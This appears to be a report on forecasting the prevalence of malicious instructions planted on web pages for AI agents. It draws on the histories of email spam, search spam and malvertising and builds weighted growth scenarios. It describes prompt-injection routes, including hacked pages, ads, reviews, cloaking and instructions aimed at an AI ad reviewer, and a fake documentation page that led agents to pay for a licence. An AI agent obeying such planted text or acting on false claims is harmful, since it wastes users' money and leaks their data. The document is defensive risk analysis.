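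Google's later figures on link spam are hard to reconcile. In its report on 2019, Google said its systems caught more than 90% of link spam. In 2022, an update detected 50 times as many link-spam sites as the previous one. If Google had already been catching 90% of such sites, catching all of them would have raised the count by only about 11%. Either the number of sites grew enormously, or the 90% covered only the kinds of link spam that Google already knew how to recognise.

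Google's Panda update of February 2011 demoted many "content farms", companies that paid writers for large numbers of cheap articles on popular search topics. Google said the change noticeably affected about 12% of US searches. That figure measures how widely the results changed, but Google did not publish the share of low-quality articles before and after the update.

Spammers who can't get their own pages to rank well can use other people's pages instead. Google's *How we fought webspam* (2018) reported that, over the previous couple of years, Google had halved the share of visited results that were spam, from a level already below 1%. It also reported that more spammers were hacking into legitimate websites in 2017. Google detected and removed more than 80% of the hacked sites from its results that year.

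Hacked spam in search results continued to fall in 2018, according to Google's *This year in Search Spam* (2019). But Google still called it "rampant" in 2020, when many websites remained vulnerable. Some spammers broke into sites, posed as the owners and used Google's tools to ask it to crawl the pages they had added. Google reported a 70% reduction in 2021. Spammers could still hack more sites even when Google kept the hacked pages out of its results.

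Attackers who plant instructions for agents could make the same move. If developers teach agents to distrust obscure sites, a comment or a hacked page on a respected site becomes more valuable to them. A falling rate of malicious instructions on new domains would then be poor evidence that the attackers had given up.

### Spam on the web and spam on the screen

Without good filters, people may see more spam in search results than its share of the web suggests. Spammers aim for the top of the results, so Castillo and Davison expect a higher share of spam there than in a random sample of pages. Filters can make that share lower than in a random sample. Google screens pages when it first visits them, checks them again after indexing them, and keeps suspected spam out of the top results when someone searches.

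Ntoulas and colleagues tested a single spam filter that examined features such as the number of words in a page's title and how repetitive the text was. It caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages in the sample and wrongly flagged 199 good ones. Removing everything it flagged would have cut the share of spam from 13.8% to 2.2%, but would also have removed 1.3% of the good pages.

That error rate would be far too high for pages as rare as those with malicious planted instructions. At the earlier estimate of at most 0.13 malicious pages per million, a filter that wrongly flagged 1.3% of good pages would remove more than 100,000 of them for each malicious page it caught. A filter that looks specifically for instructions should make fewer mistakes, but its error rate would have to be thousands of times lower to be practical.

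Search companies have strong reasons to keep improving their filters. Bad results drive users away, and downloading, storing and processing spam wastes money. Google also sees an enormous number of sites and can demote any of them without asking the owner. A spammer who depends on visitors from Google loses most of them when their site is demoted.

In 2022, Google detected five times as many spam sites as in 2021, but it also reported that clicks on scam sites fell by 50%. The number of clicks is much closer to an encounter rate than the number of sites is, so a forecast of harm to users based on the number of spam sites would have got the direction wrong.

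These are Google's own figures, and its yearly reports give no method for outsiders to check them. Spam could also triple from 0.3% to 0.9% of visits and Google's claim of "under 1%" would still be true. If 0.5% of visited results are spam, an agent that opens 20 results per task will encounter spam in about 10% of its tasks, although most of it will be advertising rather than an attack.

Spammers may continue even when filters are good. Many websites use a tag called nofollow to tell search engines to ignore links in comments, which removes much of the reward for posting them. Castillo and Davison note that spammers posted them anyway, and argue that web spam will end only when spammers believe it no longer pays. Similarly, people could keep planting instructions long after agents had stopped obeying them, so a rising count of planted instructions would not prove that the attack was working.

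### Do agents have a gatekeeper?

An agent that finds pages through a major search engine gets some of the protection that spam filters give people. The protection is probably weaker for agents, because the filters are designed to find pages that manipulate search rankings. A popular product page with one malicious review doesn't do that, and a search engine can't remove every shop that publishes reviews. An agent may also open results ranked far below the ones people usually visit, where search engines have had less reason to remove spam.

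Google's spam policy now covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google Search. It doesn't specifically mention instructions aimed at another company's agent, although Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects.

Cloaking could also get around a search engine's checks. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* describes researchers who looked for cloaking by downloading pages twice, once identifying themselves as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser. A site that targets agents could pass this test by showing the crawler and the browser the same harmless page.

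Agents also reach pages without searching, by following links or opening addresses from users or emails. A search engine can't filter pages reached in these ways. Browser warnings and company blocklists may help, but they cover only sites already identified as dangerous.

Even a small amount of unfiltered reading can account for most of the risk. In this invented example, only 5% of the pages an agent reads come from addresses that someone gives it:

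| How the agent reaches the page | Share of pages read | Malicious pages per million read this way | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 80% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Links | 15% | 1 | 0.15 |
| Direct addresses | 5% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.73 per million |

A perfect search filter would reduce the agent's encounter rate by only 11%, from 0.73 to 0.65 per million. A company could lower the rate much further by restricting which addresses the agent may open directly. The company would have to record how its own agents reach each page to know whether they resemble this example.

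The history of search spam is therefore a good reason to expect that agents will rarely encounter planted instructions, but only if they depend on a well-filtered search engine. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that opens links from strangers' emails, because search filters don't screen those links.

### Ordinary businesses cheated too

Many of those who manipulated search results were selling ordinary products. In 2006, Google temporarily removed the German websites of the carmaker BMW and the office-equipment company Ricoh from its results for using deceptive redirects. Both were legitimate sites with useful content. An industry grew up around improving search rankings, and the line between honest optimisation and spam was never clear.

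Competition encouraged spam. Castillo and Davison explain that when a spammer's page rises, honest businesses fall in the rankings and may be tempted to copy the spammer's methods. A model based only on criminals' profits would therefore have missed an important source of growth, although these examples don't show what share of spam came from ordinary businesses.

The threat of removal from search results gave businesses a reason to avoid spam. A hotel might earn $10,000 a month from search visitors and expect hidden keywords to add 5%, or $500. If there is a 2% chance each month that Google will catch the hotel and remove it for three months, the expected loss is 2% of $30,000, or $600. That is more than the hotel would gain, even though it would probably get away with the trick for years.

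The same hotel might instead hide a recommendation for AI assistants to read. If the assistants' developers ignore the text but never penalise the site, the hotel risks nothing with them by trying. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, notes that white-on-white text has appeared in a US court filing, so sellers aren't the only ones tempted to hide text.

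A forecaster should therefore model promotional instructions separately from those meant for theft, and base the promotional model on how many businesses compete for AI recommendations and what penalties they face.

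## Malicious advertising: how it grew and what limited it

In malicious advertising, or malvertising, attackers buy advertising space on a respected website, often through several intermediaries. This lets them reach its visitors without breaking into the site or climbing the search rankings.

A site that carries ads, known as the publisher, usually doesn't choose them. It puts a short piece of code called an ad tag on the page. When someone opens the page, the tag makes their browser request an ad from an ad network, a company that matches publishers with advertisers. The network can supply an ad or resell the space to another network, which may resell it again. The last company in this chain decides what the browser loads, though the publisher deals only with the first. In *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue*, Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues (2014) found that ad space was auctioned up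 to 15 times before a harmless ad was served and up to 30 times before a malicious one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Knowing Your Enemy*, traced one such chain in June 2011. The home page of a popular games site requested an ad from Google, whose exchange, DoubleClick, passed the request to adsloader.com, a network that attackers had set up with a name much like a legitimate company's. The network displayed an ordinary image but also loaded an invisible frame, which sent the browser through another site to a fake virus scanner. The scanner tried to get the visitor to download malware. The attackers hadn't needed to hack the games site or Google.

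The scammers also hid the scam from investigators. The fake network never sent visitors from the same internet address to the scam twice, and it targeted only visitors who seemed to be using Internet Explorer. The campaign rotated through at least 24 ad networks, 16 redirecting sites and 84 fake scanners. Google Safe Browsing, a blocklist that browsers use to warn people about dangerous sites, detected four of the redirecting sites, 11 of the fake scanners and none of the ad networks.

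### From the first cases to routine use

Banner ads appeared on the web in 1994, but Channel Futures' *‘Malvertising’ Attacks on Record Pace* (2016) dates the discovery of the first malvertising campaigns to 2007. In September 2009, an ad on the New York Times website told readers their computers were infected and they should install a program, which was malware. A similar attack hit the social media site TweetMeme a year later, according to *The murky waters of the Internet* (2013).

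By 2011, malicious advertising was routine. Li and colleagues found that attackers had tricked 86 well-known, legitimate ad networks into sending browsers to malicious ones. The resale of ad space was a large part of the problem. DoubleClick appeared in 101 of the malicious chains that existing scanners detected, but it connected directly to a malicious site in only eight of them.

### How common it was

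Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues (2008), in *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us*, measured web pages that install malware as soon as someone visits them, whether or not the malware comes through an ad. An automated screen picked out suspicious pages from the billions in Google's collection. The researchers then opened these pages in an unpatched copy of Internet Explorer and watched for about two minutes for changed files or new programs. Between January and October 2007, they checked 66.5 million addresses and found that 3.4 million, or 5%, were malicious. This percentage overstates how common such pages were on the web, because the researchers checked only pages the screen had flagged. The share of Google searches that returned at least one malicious address rose during the year to about 1.3%.

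Only 2% of the sites that led visitors to malware did so through ads, according to *Drive-by Downloads via Ads* (Provos, 2008), a section of a later version of the study. But those sites made up 12% of the total when each site was weighted by how often it appeared in Google search results. The average site with a malicious ad therefore appeared nearly seven times as often as the average site that led to malware in some other way.

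Li and colleagues visited the home pages of the 90,000 most popular websites every three days from June to October 2011, loading each page about three times per visit. Of the 53,100 that carried ads, just over 1% led to malvertising at least once. The researchers found many of these with their own detector, which looked for suspicious chains of sites. Safe Browsing and a Microsoft scanner had together flagged only 286 pages, or about 0.5%, between June and September.

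Zarras and colleagues counted ads instead of sites. Over three months, they collected 673,596 distinct ads and flagged 6,601. About 73% of those were flagged because they came from domains on more than five blocklists, rather than because the researchers had observed an attack. Some of the pages they visited came from an antivirus company's list of pages that had behaved maliciously before, so the sample probably had a higher share of bad ads than a user would see in ordinary browsing.

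| Study | Unit | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| Provos and colleagues, 2007 | Google searches with at least one malicious result | Up to about 1.3% |
| Li and colleagues, 2011 | Popular home pages with ads, over about four months | Just over 1% |
| Zarras and colleagues, published 2014 | Distinct ads | About 1% |

The three measurements use different units, so they don't show that the rate stayed at 1% for years. Li and colleagues loaded each page roughly 130 times. If each affected page showed a malicious ad only once, the rate was about one in 13,000 page loads, and it would be higher if the ads appeared repeatedly. How often an agent encounters a malicious ad depends on the rate per page load, not on the share of sites that ever carried one.

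Popular sites were no safer from malicious ads than other sites. In the data of Zarras and colleagues, the 10,000 most popular sites served 77% of all ads and 82% of the malicious ones, so attackers seem to have targeted the sites with the most visitors. Planted instructions are currently less common on popular domains, but attackers could change that by buying ads that contain them. An agent that works from the page as a browser displays it may read these ads, while one that downloads only the page's own code will usually miss them, because ads load separately.

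### Screening and removal

Ad networks can remove a malicious ad from thousands of sites at once. Provos found that attacks through ads came in short spikes, whereas hacked websites stayed dangerous longer because each owner had to clean up separately. Instructions planted through ads might follow the same pattern, so a monthly scan could easily miss a serious outbreak.

Larger networks generally screened ads better, according to Zarras and colleagues. At some small networks, more than a third of the ads were malicious. But one large network, which served almost 3% of all ads, also delivered a significant amount of the malvertising. The researchers proposed a shared blocklist, and a temporary ban from auctions for networks that deliver malicious ads.

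Blocklists were often too slow. In Li and colleagues' data, malicious domains were active for about three days on average. Among attacks that both Safe Browsing and the researchers' detector caught, Safe Browsing took an average of 10.5 days longer. Many attackers would have moved to a new domain before Safe Browsing caught them.

Attackers also made their ads hard to test. Channel Futures describes ads that turned malicious only after a network had approved them, and others that attacked only every 10th or 20th visitor. If an ad attacks one visitor in 20 at random, a scanner has a 5% chance of seeing the attack if it loads the ad once, and needs to load it 59 times for a 95% chance. The scanner would also have to keep changing its internet address to catch an attack from the fake network from 2011.

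### Was the rise 260%, 80% or 60%?

In 2015, the security company RiskIQ announced that the number of malicious ads had risen 260% in a year. But the company's counts, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Ads Soar 260% Over the Past Year* (2015), rose only 80%, from 250,000 in the first half of 2014 to 450,000 in the first half of 2015. The number of distinct malicious ads rose 60%, from 50,000 to 80,000.

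| Figure | Growth in a year | Doubling time | Growth over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 260% | 6.5 months | 13 times |
| All malicious ads | 80% | 14 months | 3.2 times |
| Distinct malicious ads | 60% | 18 months | 2.6 times |

RiskIQ's next figures don't fit these counts either. eWeek's *RiskIQ Researchers Find Malicious Ads in 1 of Every 250 Web Pages* reported that fraudulent or malicious ads rose 132% in 2016, to 7.6 million on nearly 2 billion pages, which implies about 3.3 million in 2015. To match the 450,000 in the first half of 2015, the second half would need more than six times as many. It seems more likely that RiskIQ changed its definition or scanned more pages.

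Another security company, Cyphort (2015), reported that malvertising campaigns had increased by 325%. According to The Verge Today's *Advertising malware rates have tripled in the last year, according to report* (2015), Cyphort took monthly samples of the 100,000 most-visited domains between June 2014 and February 2015, and only 407 served an infected ad at the peak. If the count rose by 325% to reach that peak, it started at about 96. The biggest jump came in August, when DoubleClick served a large infection. One infected network can reach hundreds of sites, so a few incidents might explain most of the rise.

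Cyphort's yearly totals grew more slowly. Channel Futures gives 910 attacks in 2014, 1,654 in 2015 and a projected 2,102 in 2016, increases of 82% and 27%. The 2015 figure is hard to compare with the 2014 one because Cyphort had to change its method after February 2015, when an update to Angler, a popular set of tools for attacking browsers, hid most of the malicious ads from the company's scans. With the old method, attacks would have appeared to collapse.

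None of the academic studies tracked malicious ads with one method over several years, so they can't confirm or refute growth in a particular year. But they make it very unlikely that growth of 260% a year was normal. At that rate, malicious ads would have spread from 1% of sites in 2011, the figure from Li and colleagues, to every site in less than four years, whereas Cyphort's peak was 0.4% of domains.

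Later claims have similar problems. The Media Trust's *Cover Your Digital Assets 2022* (2022) reported that malware in digital media had grown almost fivefold since 2016. Over five years, that is about 38% a year, far below the growth rates in earlier headlines. The company based the figure on its own detections, which would also rise if it scanned more ads. In 2026, its chief executive said malvertising had overtaken email as the main way of delivering malware. CSO Online's *Targeted advertising is also targeting malware* (2026) noted that a company selling ad scanning may have an interest in exaggerating the threat. Neither claim gives the number of malicious ads per million shown, which a forecaster would need.

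Forecasters should therefore ask for the counts behind any percentage about planted instructions, including Google's 32%, and for the number of pages searched. Suppose a company reports that detections have risen 300%, from 1,000 to 4,000. If it searched twice as many pages in the second year, and its new scanner caught 50% more of the planted instructions on each page, then:

*growth in prevalence = 4 / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.33 times*

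The real increase would be 33%. The company's count would be accurate, but a forecast based on the 300% would be wildly wrong.

### Google's 8.3 billion removed ads

Google publishes a much larger count each year. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, Google blocked or removed 5.5 billion ads in 2023, 5.1 billion in 2024 and 8.3 billion in 2025. The last increase is 63%, but it could have come from more bad ads, better detection or stricter rules:

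*ads removed = bad ads submitted × share that Google catches*

Two invented explanations fit the 2024 and 2025 totals equally well:

| Explanation | Bad ads submitted | Share caught | Bad ads missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google got better at catching them | 10 billion in both years | 51%, then 83% | 4.9 billion, then 1.7 billion |
| Advertisers submitted more | 5.7 billion, then 9.2 billion | 90% in both years | 0.6 billion, then 0.9 billion |

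The number of bad ads that get through falls by about two-thirds in the first case and rises by 63% in the second, so the same removal count could mean that users were much safer or in more danger.

EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reported that Google's account suspensions moved the other way, falling 36% from 39.2 million to 24.9 million. Google attributes part of the change to an 80% reduction in mistaken suspensions, which it achieved by verifying advertisers and judging ads more precisely. Suspending fewer accounts could also have raised the number of ads removed. A scammer suspended after ten bad ads adds ten to the total, but might add a thousand if Google leaves the account open and blocks each ad separately.

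Most of the 8.3 billion removed ads weren't attacks. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* (2026) links 602 million of them, about 7%, to scams. The rest include ads that broke rules on trademarks, copyright and personalisation. Google also reports that it stopped over 99% of the 8.3 billion before anyone saw them. Up to 83 million therefore started running before Google removed them, and the total excludes any ads it never caught.

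Google now uses its Gemini model to screen ads, which gives scammers a reason to plant instructions for an AI reviewer, as someone did on the scam page that Unit 42 found. If such instructions worked, Google's removal count would fall.

### After browsers closed the holes

Many early malicious ads infected computers without a click by exploiting flaws in the browser or in add-ons such as Java and Flash, which played video and animation. Criminals automated these attacks with exploit kits such as Angler. The security company Trend Micro counted 17 flaws that exploit kits began to target in 2015, 13 of them in Flash.

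Browser makers gradually closed these routes. They made browsers update automatically, restricted Flash, and removed it after Adobe ended support in 2020. A malicious ad could still appear on a reputable site, but it usually had to persuade the visitor to do something.

Attackers were already good at deceiving people. The New York Times ad in 2009 had relied on a false warning, and scams accounted for 66 of the 286 pages that the scanners flagged in Li and colleagues' study. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in 2015 fake software updates overtook exploit kits as the most popular way to install malware. The most common lure was a fake Flash update. Flash was still full of usable flaws at the time, so better browsers can't be the only reason for the change. Deception may have been less work than finding new flaws as companies fixed the old ones.

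Deception works on fewer people than malware does, but it can earn more from each. Zarras and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack through Yahoo's ads around New Year 2014 caused 27,000 infections an hour. The estimate is based on a typical infection rate of 9%, which implies about 300,000 visitors an hour. At the 18 cents per infected computer that Herley cites, those infections would be worth about $4,900 an hour. If a scam ad fooled only one in 1,000 of the same visitors, it would need to take about $16 from each of its 300 victims an hour to earn as much. Many scams take far more than that, so making browsers safer didn't necessarily make malicious ads unprofitable. In 2025, Google still suspended 4 million accounts for activity related to scams.

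Better defences could change attacks on agents in the same way. If developers train models to ignore orders on web pages, an attacker can replace the order with a false claim. The fake Python documentation came close to this by presenting a $3 licence as the solution to an error. An agent that believes the claim and buys the licence is acting on false information, not obeying a planted instruction. Scans might then find fewer planted instructions each year while agents keep losing money to the same kinds of pages.

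## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Anyone can predict that planted instructions will become more common. The prediction is of little use to a safety-case reviewer unless it comes with a number, a date and a way to tell whether it came true. A forecaster can get there in five steps:

1. Fix the quantity, the channel, the date and the rule for deciding the outcome.
2. Choose a starting value, with a range around it.
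3. Choose the shapes that growth might take.
4. Give each shape a weight, meaning the probability that it will turn out to be roughly right.
5. Write down which observations would change the weights.

### A question that someone can settle

For web pages, the question might be by what factor the number of malicious planted instructions per million pages will change between Common Crawl's October 2026 and October 2028 releases. The resolution rule, which sets out how to decide the answer, should specify the phrase list, the definition of "malicious" and the people who will check the matches. It should also require a count of hosts, so that one operator with thousands of pages can't determine the answer alone.

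Attackers will have changed their wording by 2028. The rule can allow for this by having the researchers update their phrase list then and run the new list on both releases. Some bias will remain, because a list written in 2028 will match that year's attacks best.

The starting value is very uncertain. The data from Khodayari and colleagues give at most 0.13 malicious pages per million if theft and destruction both count, but 0.008 if only theft does. If their phrase list found one malicious page in five, the higher figure should be 0.65. The top of this range is about 80 times the bottom, a bigger difference than two years of fast growth would make.

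A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by setting the starting rate to an index of 1 and predicting only the growth. An error that affects both counts equally then cancels out. But a company that wants to know how many planted instructions its agents will read still has to multiply the index by an actual rate.

### The three histories compared

| | Email spam | Search-engine spam | Malicious advertising |
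|---|---|---|---|
| Lag from adoption to abuse | 3 to 25 years, depending on the starting date | Unknown, but about 7% of sampled pages were spam by 2002 | 13 years from the first banner ads to the first known campaigns |
| Fastest measured growth | About 4 times a year, relative to other email | About 1.4 times a year, relative to other pages | 1.6 to 1.8 times a year, by one company's counts |
| Level reached | 65% to 82% of email in 2004, and perhaps 90% by 2010 | 13.8% of English pages in 2004 | About 1% of popular home pages with ads in 2011 |
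| What limited it | Filters, blacklists, botnet takedowns and pressure on payments | Changes to ranking, filters and removal from results | Screening by ad networks and safer browsers |
| Produced and encountered | 65% of email sent, but about one inbox message in 7,900 with a filter like Gmail's | 13.8% of pages, but under 1% of visited results in later years | 1% of home pages over four months, but perhaps one page load in 13,000 |

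Email grew faster than the other two precedents, whose histories fit growth of about 1.5 times a year better than growth of three or four times. A forecaster who uses email as the only precedent will probably predict too much growth.

In every column, people encountered much less abuse than you would expect from the total. Email providers and search engines created some of that gap, so a forecaster shouldn't assume the same gap for agents that open addresses directly.

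The lags are the least useful part of the table. An attack on agents could arrive much sooner, as malicious skills did on ClawHub, because criminals already have ways to sell stolen passwords and collect cryptocurrency.

### Abuse that came late or stayed small

These histories are also a biased sample. People study email spam, search spam and malicious advertising because they became big problems. Channels where abuse stayed rare left few measurements and no annual reports. The growth rates of successful kinds of abuse therefore can't show how likely a new kind is to succeed.

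Internet telephony is another useful case because experts expected it to repeat the history of email. Calls over the internet cost almost nothing, so spammers seemed likely to start phoning people. In October 2004, MIT Technology Review's *Kill Voice Spam Before It Grows* warned that spammers could fill people's voicemail with audio advertisements. The industry called the threat SPIT (spam over internet telephony) but had no broad effort to prevent it. *SPIDER*, Fraunhofer FOKUS's page for a research project that ran from 2006 to 2008, said SPIT could be at least as annoying as email spam.

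For years, there was very little spam over internet telephony (SPIT). Seltzer (2006), in *SPIT*, called the problem "largely theory so far", although there had been some reports from Japan. In CircleID's *SPIT is in Everyone's Mouth, Though Not Yet in Everyone's Ears*, a researcher at another Fraunhofer institute wrote that, as far as his team knew, SPIT had not appeared on real networks. His team had to write software to generate it so that people could test their defences.

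Keromytis, in *A Survey of Voice Over IP Security Research*, counted 197 publications around 2009. Roughly a quarter dealt with spam over internet telephony (SPIT), although he said it was not yet a major issue. He thought that experience with email spam and telemarketing justified the effort. Only 4% of the publications dealt with service abuse, such as billing fraud, despite some well-known fraud cases. The number of papers about an attack is therefore weak evidence that criminals will use it, and the many papers about prompt injection are weak evidence in the same way.

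Low cost wasn't enough to start the abuse either. Around 2010, ADMIN Magazine calculated that 5,000 internet calls cost a marketer as much as one conventional call, but it still reported that experts expected voice spam to become a significant problem "in the near future".

Something like the predicted problem did eventually arrive. In late 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received about 63,000 complaints a month about illegal robocalls, which play a recorded message. In a later report, the FTC said complaints had reached about 200,000 a month in late 2012, and blamed internet telephony, fake caller IDs and automatic dialling. Complaints had therefore multiplied by about 1.5 each year. They then grew more slowly, to an average of over 375,000 a month in the year to September 2017.

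Complaints are an imperfect measure of unwanted calls. Tu, Doupé and colleagues say in *SoK* that the FTC received more than 22 million complaints about unwanted calls in 2014, about five times the 2017 total implied by the FTC's monthly robocall figure. The FTC received just over two million Do Not Call complaints in the 2023 fiscal year, or roughly 170,000 a month, but people may have stopped complaining without getting fewer calls. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (2024) cites estimates that as many as half of all calls are unwanted.

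Whether the 2004 warning was right depends on how one reads it. Cheap internet calls led to a flood of phone spam, but it took years and reached people on ordinary phones too. A forecast question about internet voicemail would therefore resolve differently from one about unwanted calls in general.

Bluetooth worms are a better example of abuse that stayed small. They were supposed to spread between phones over short-range radio, and related viruses could spread through picture messages. *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses* (2009) modelled both kinds. A virus can infect only phones that run the operating system it was written for. If few phones run that system, most of an infected phone's contacts are immune, and a virus that spreads through messages soon runs out of phones to infect.

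For example, if an infected phone has ten contacts and 5% of phones are vulnerable, it can infect an average of 0.5 others, so the outbreak dies out. At 15%, it can infect 1.5 others and the outbreak can grow. Using real phone records, the researchers put the threshold for picture-message viruses at a market share of 9.5%. Symbian, an early smartphone operating system, ran on only about 3.2% of all phones. Bluetooth viruses could spread below the threshold, but at a share of 1% they needed months to reach every vulnerable phone.

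*A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) reported that the many known phone viruses had still not caused a real outbreak, and attributed this to low market shares. But Android already ran on most new smartphones by then, and Bluetooth worms still didn't become a common problem. App stores and permission prompts probably helped. Crossing the calculated threshold may so be necessary for an outbreak but not sufficient. The comparison with planted instructions is loose, because a malicious web page doesn't need its victims to infect each other.

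Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much these cases should matter. If *s* out of *n* past cases were successes, the rule puts the chance that the next one succeeds at:

*(s + 1) / (n + 2)*

Based only on the three histories, all of which showed growth, the chance is 4/5, or 80%. Bluetooth worms count as a failure. For a two-year forecast, so does Internet telephony, because voice spam was still mostly theoretical two years after the 2004 warning. Including both lowers the chance to 4/7, or 57%. If there are five more failures that nobody remembers, it falls to 33%.

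The rule treats the cases as equally relevant and independent, which they aren't. Planted instructions already exist, and Google has measured a rise in the malicious ones, so they are further along than voice spam was in 2006. But even two counter-cases make a large difference when there are only three successes.

### Three shapes of growth

Exponential growth multiplies the rate by the same factor each year. If *x₀* is the starting rate, *g* is the yearly factor and *t* is the time in years, then:

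*x(t) = x₀ × g^t*

S-shaped growth starts in almost the same way but slows as it approaches a ceiling, *L*. For instance, attackers may run out of sites where they can post. A common formula is:

*x(t) = L / (1 + (L/x₀ − 1) × g^(−t))*

Threshold growth stays flat until conditions change at time *T*, perhaps because many agents gain the ability to pay. The rate then moves quickly towards a new level. In one simple version, it closes half of the remaining gap each year:

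*x(t) = x₀ before T*

*x(t) = L − (L − x₀) × 0.5^(t − T) after T*

Every curve in the table starts at 1. The exponential and S-shaped curves both begin at Google's figure of 32% growth a quarter, which is roughly a tripling each year.

| Shape | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.32 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 85 |
| S-shaped, with a ceiling of 20 | 1.30 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 16 |
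| Threshold after 1 year, with a new level of 590 | 1 | 1 | 296 | 516 |

After three months, the exponential and S-shaped cases differ by less than 2%. If researchers found about 100 malicious pages, chance alone could easily change their count by 20%, so they couldn't tell the two cases apart even after a year. By the fourth year, the exponential case is five times as high as the S-shaped one.

The threshold case is even harder to forecast, because for the first year it looks exactly like no growth, much as email spam did in 2001 before its surge. A better statistical fit to the early counts would not have predicted that surge. To judge whether there is a threshold, a forecaster has to look at attackers' incentives, but O'Donnell's failed forecast for Mac malware shows how imprecise that can be.

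### A two-year forecast

If the malicious rate in October 2026 is set to 1, growth by a factor of 1.5 a year would bring it to 1.5², or 2.25, by October 2028. That is the fastest growth consistent with the archive check, which covers planted instructions of all kinds. At the pace of Google's increase, 32% a quarter, the rate would reach 1.32⁸, or about 9.2.

The threshold case needs a level from the histories. Malicious advertising seems the most suitable source because it also put attacks in front of visitors to ordinary websites. One malicious ad in 13,000 page loads is about 77 per million. Dividing that by a starting rate of 0.13 per million gives an index of about 590. If the threshold comes after one year and the rate closes half the gap to that level in the following year, the index reaches about 300.

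The counter-cases justify adding a case with no growth. The weights below are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Case | Index after two years | Weight using only the three histories | Weight after adding the counter-cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 1.5 times a year | 2.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 32% a quarter | 9.2 | 30% | 25% |
| Threshold | 300 | 25% | 10% |
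| **Median** | | **9.2** | **2.25** |
| **Mean** | | **79** | **33** |

The counter-cases raise the weight on no growth to 40%, close to the 43% that Laplace's rule gives. They reduce the weight on the threshold case the most, because people expected voice spam and phone viruses to take off suddenly and neither did. The weights on steady growth change less, since there is some direct evidence for it.

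To find the median, a forecaster adds up the weights from the lowest outcome until they reach 50%. No growth accounts for 40%, and growth of 1.5 times a year brings the total to 65%, so the median is 2.25. The mean multiplies each outcome by its weight:

*0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 2.25 + 0.25 × 9.2 + 0.10 × 300 ≈ 33*

The threshold case contributes 30 of the 33 in the mean. There is a 90% chance that the index will be 9.2 or lower, which is less than a third of the mean. Reporting only the median would hide the possibility of a jump, but the mean alone is far from any of the four outcomes.

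The mean also depends heavily on the level chosen for the jump. If planting moved halfway towards 1% of all pages, instead of 77 per million, the index would reach about 38,000 and the mean about 3,850, but the median would still be 2.25. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the cases and their weights, particularly when someone uses the mean to estimate expected losses.

A real forecast would give each case a range, since growth of exactly 1.5 times a year is very unlikely. Using ranges would smooth out the jumps in the median but wouldn't bring it close to the mean.

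### What a quiet year would change

The forecaster should decide in advance how new evidence will change the weights. Otherwise it is easy to explain away a bad prediction. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

*new weight = old weight × chance of the evidence in that case ÷ total for all cases*

Imagine that a scan in October 2027 finds the index still below 2. The chances of seeing this in each case are also judgments:

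| Case | Old weight | Chance of an index below 2 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 40% | 95% | 54% |
| 1.5 times a year | 25% | 80% | 28% |
| 32% a quarter | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Threshold after one year | 10% | 90% | 13% |

A quiet year nearly rules out growth of 32% a quarter but makes the threshold case slightly more likely. The mean forecast for October 2028 rises from 33 to about 40, even though a quiet year seems like good news. It rises because the example puts the jump after the first year, so a quiet first year is expected in the threshold case. If the jump were equally likely in either year, the probability of the threshold case would drop to about 7%.

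Evidence other than counts can also change the weights. If the maker of a widely used phishing kit added hidden instructions by default, the threshold case should get much more weight, even before web scans showed a rise. If payment companies required human approval for every purchase by an agent, the fraud case should get less, though vandalism and password theft could continue.

### How fast agents are spreading

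To predict encounters from the index, a forecaster also has to estimate growth in agent use. Several measures from 2025 and 2026 show rapid growth, but they count very different things.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used company records to study Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. This growth was measured, but the data cover only one company's product, and most of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

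Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools published for agents. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show how often agents called the tools. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, so they are a poor guide to agents that shop or handle email.

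Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, measured a more than fifteenfold rise in "user action" crawling by AI systems during 2025. This is probably the closest measure of how often AI systems open pages for people. The rise started from a low level, since all AI bots other than Google's main crawler made up only 4.2% of requests for web pages that year.

| Measure | Change or level | Main limitation |
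|---|---|---|
| Weekly Codex users (Johnston and colleagues) | More than 5 times, January to June 2026 | One product |
| Share of tool use that changes something (Stein) | 27% to 65%, November 2024 to February 2026 | Counts downloads |
| "User action" crawling (Cloudflare) | More than 15 times during 2025 | Doesn't show what the AI systems did with the pages |

Larger numbers in the news are less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, according to HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots. That is a factor of about 80, but without the starting level, the traffic could still be very small.

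SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reported that "agentic bots" produced 57.4% of web traffic in June. But *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, describes Cloudflare's threshold as more than half of traffic being non-human, which would include bots of every kind. It also reports that 52% of crawler requests were for AI training. A training crawler copies pages for later use and can't be tricked into buying a licence while crawling. A forecaster who counted all this traffic as agents at work would greatly overestimate the number of possible victims.

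Training crawlers may still affect which instructions people plant. They made only 22% of crawler requests in spring 2025, so site owners now have more reason to add instructions against AI scrapers.

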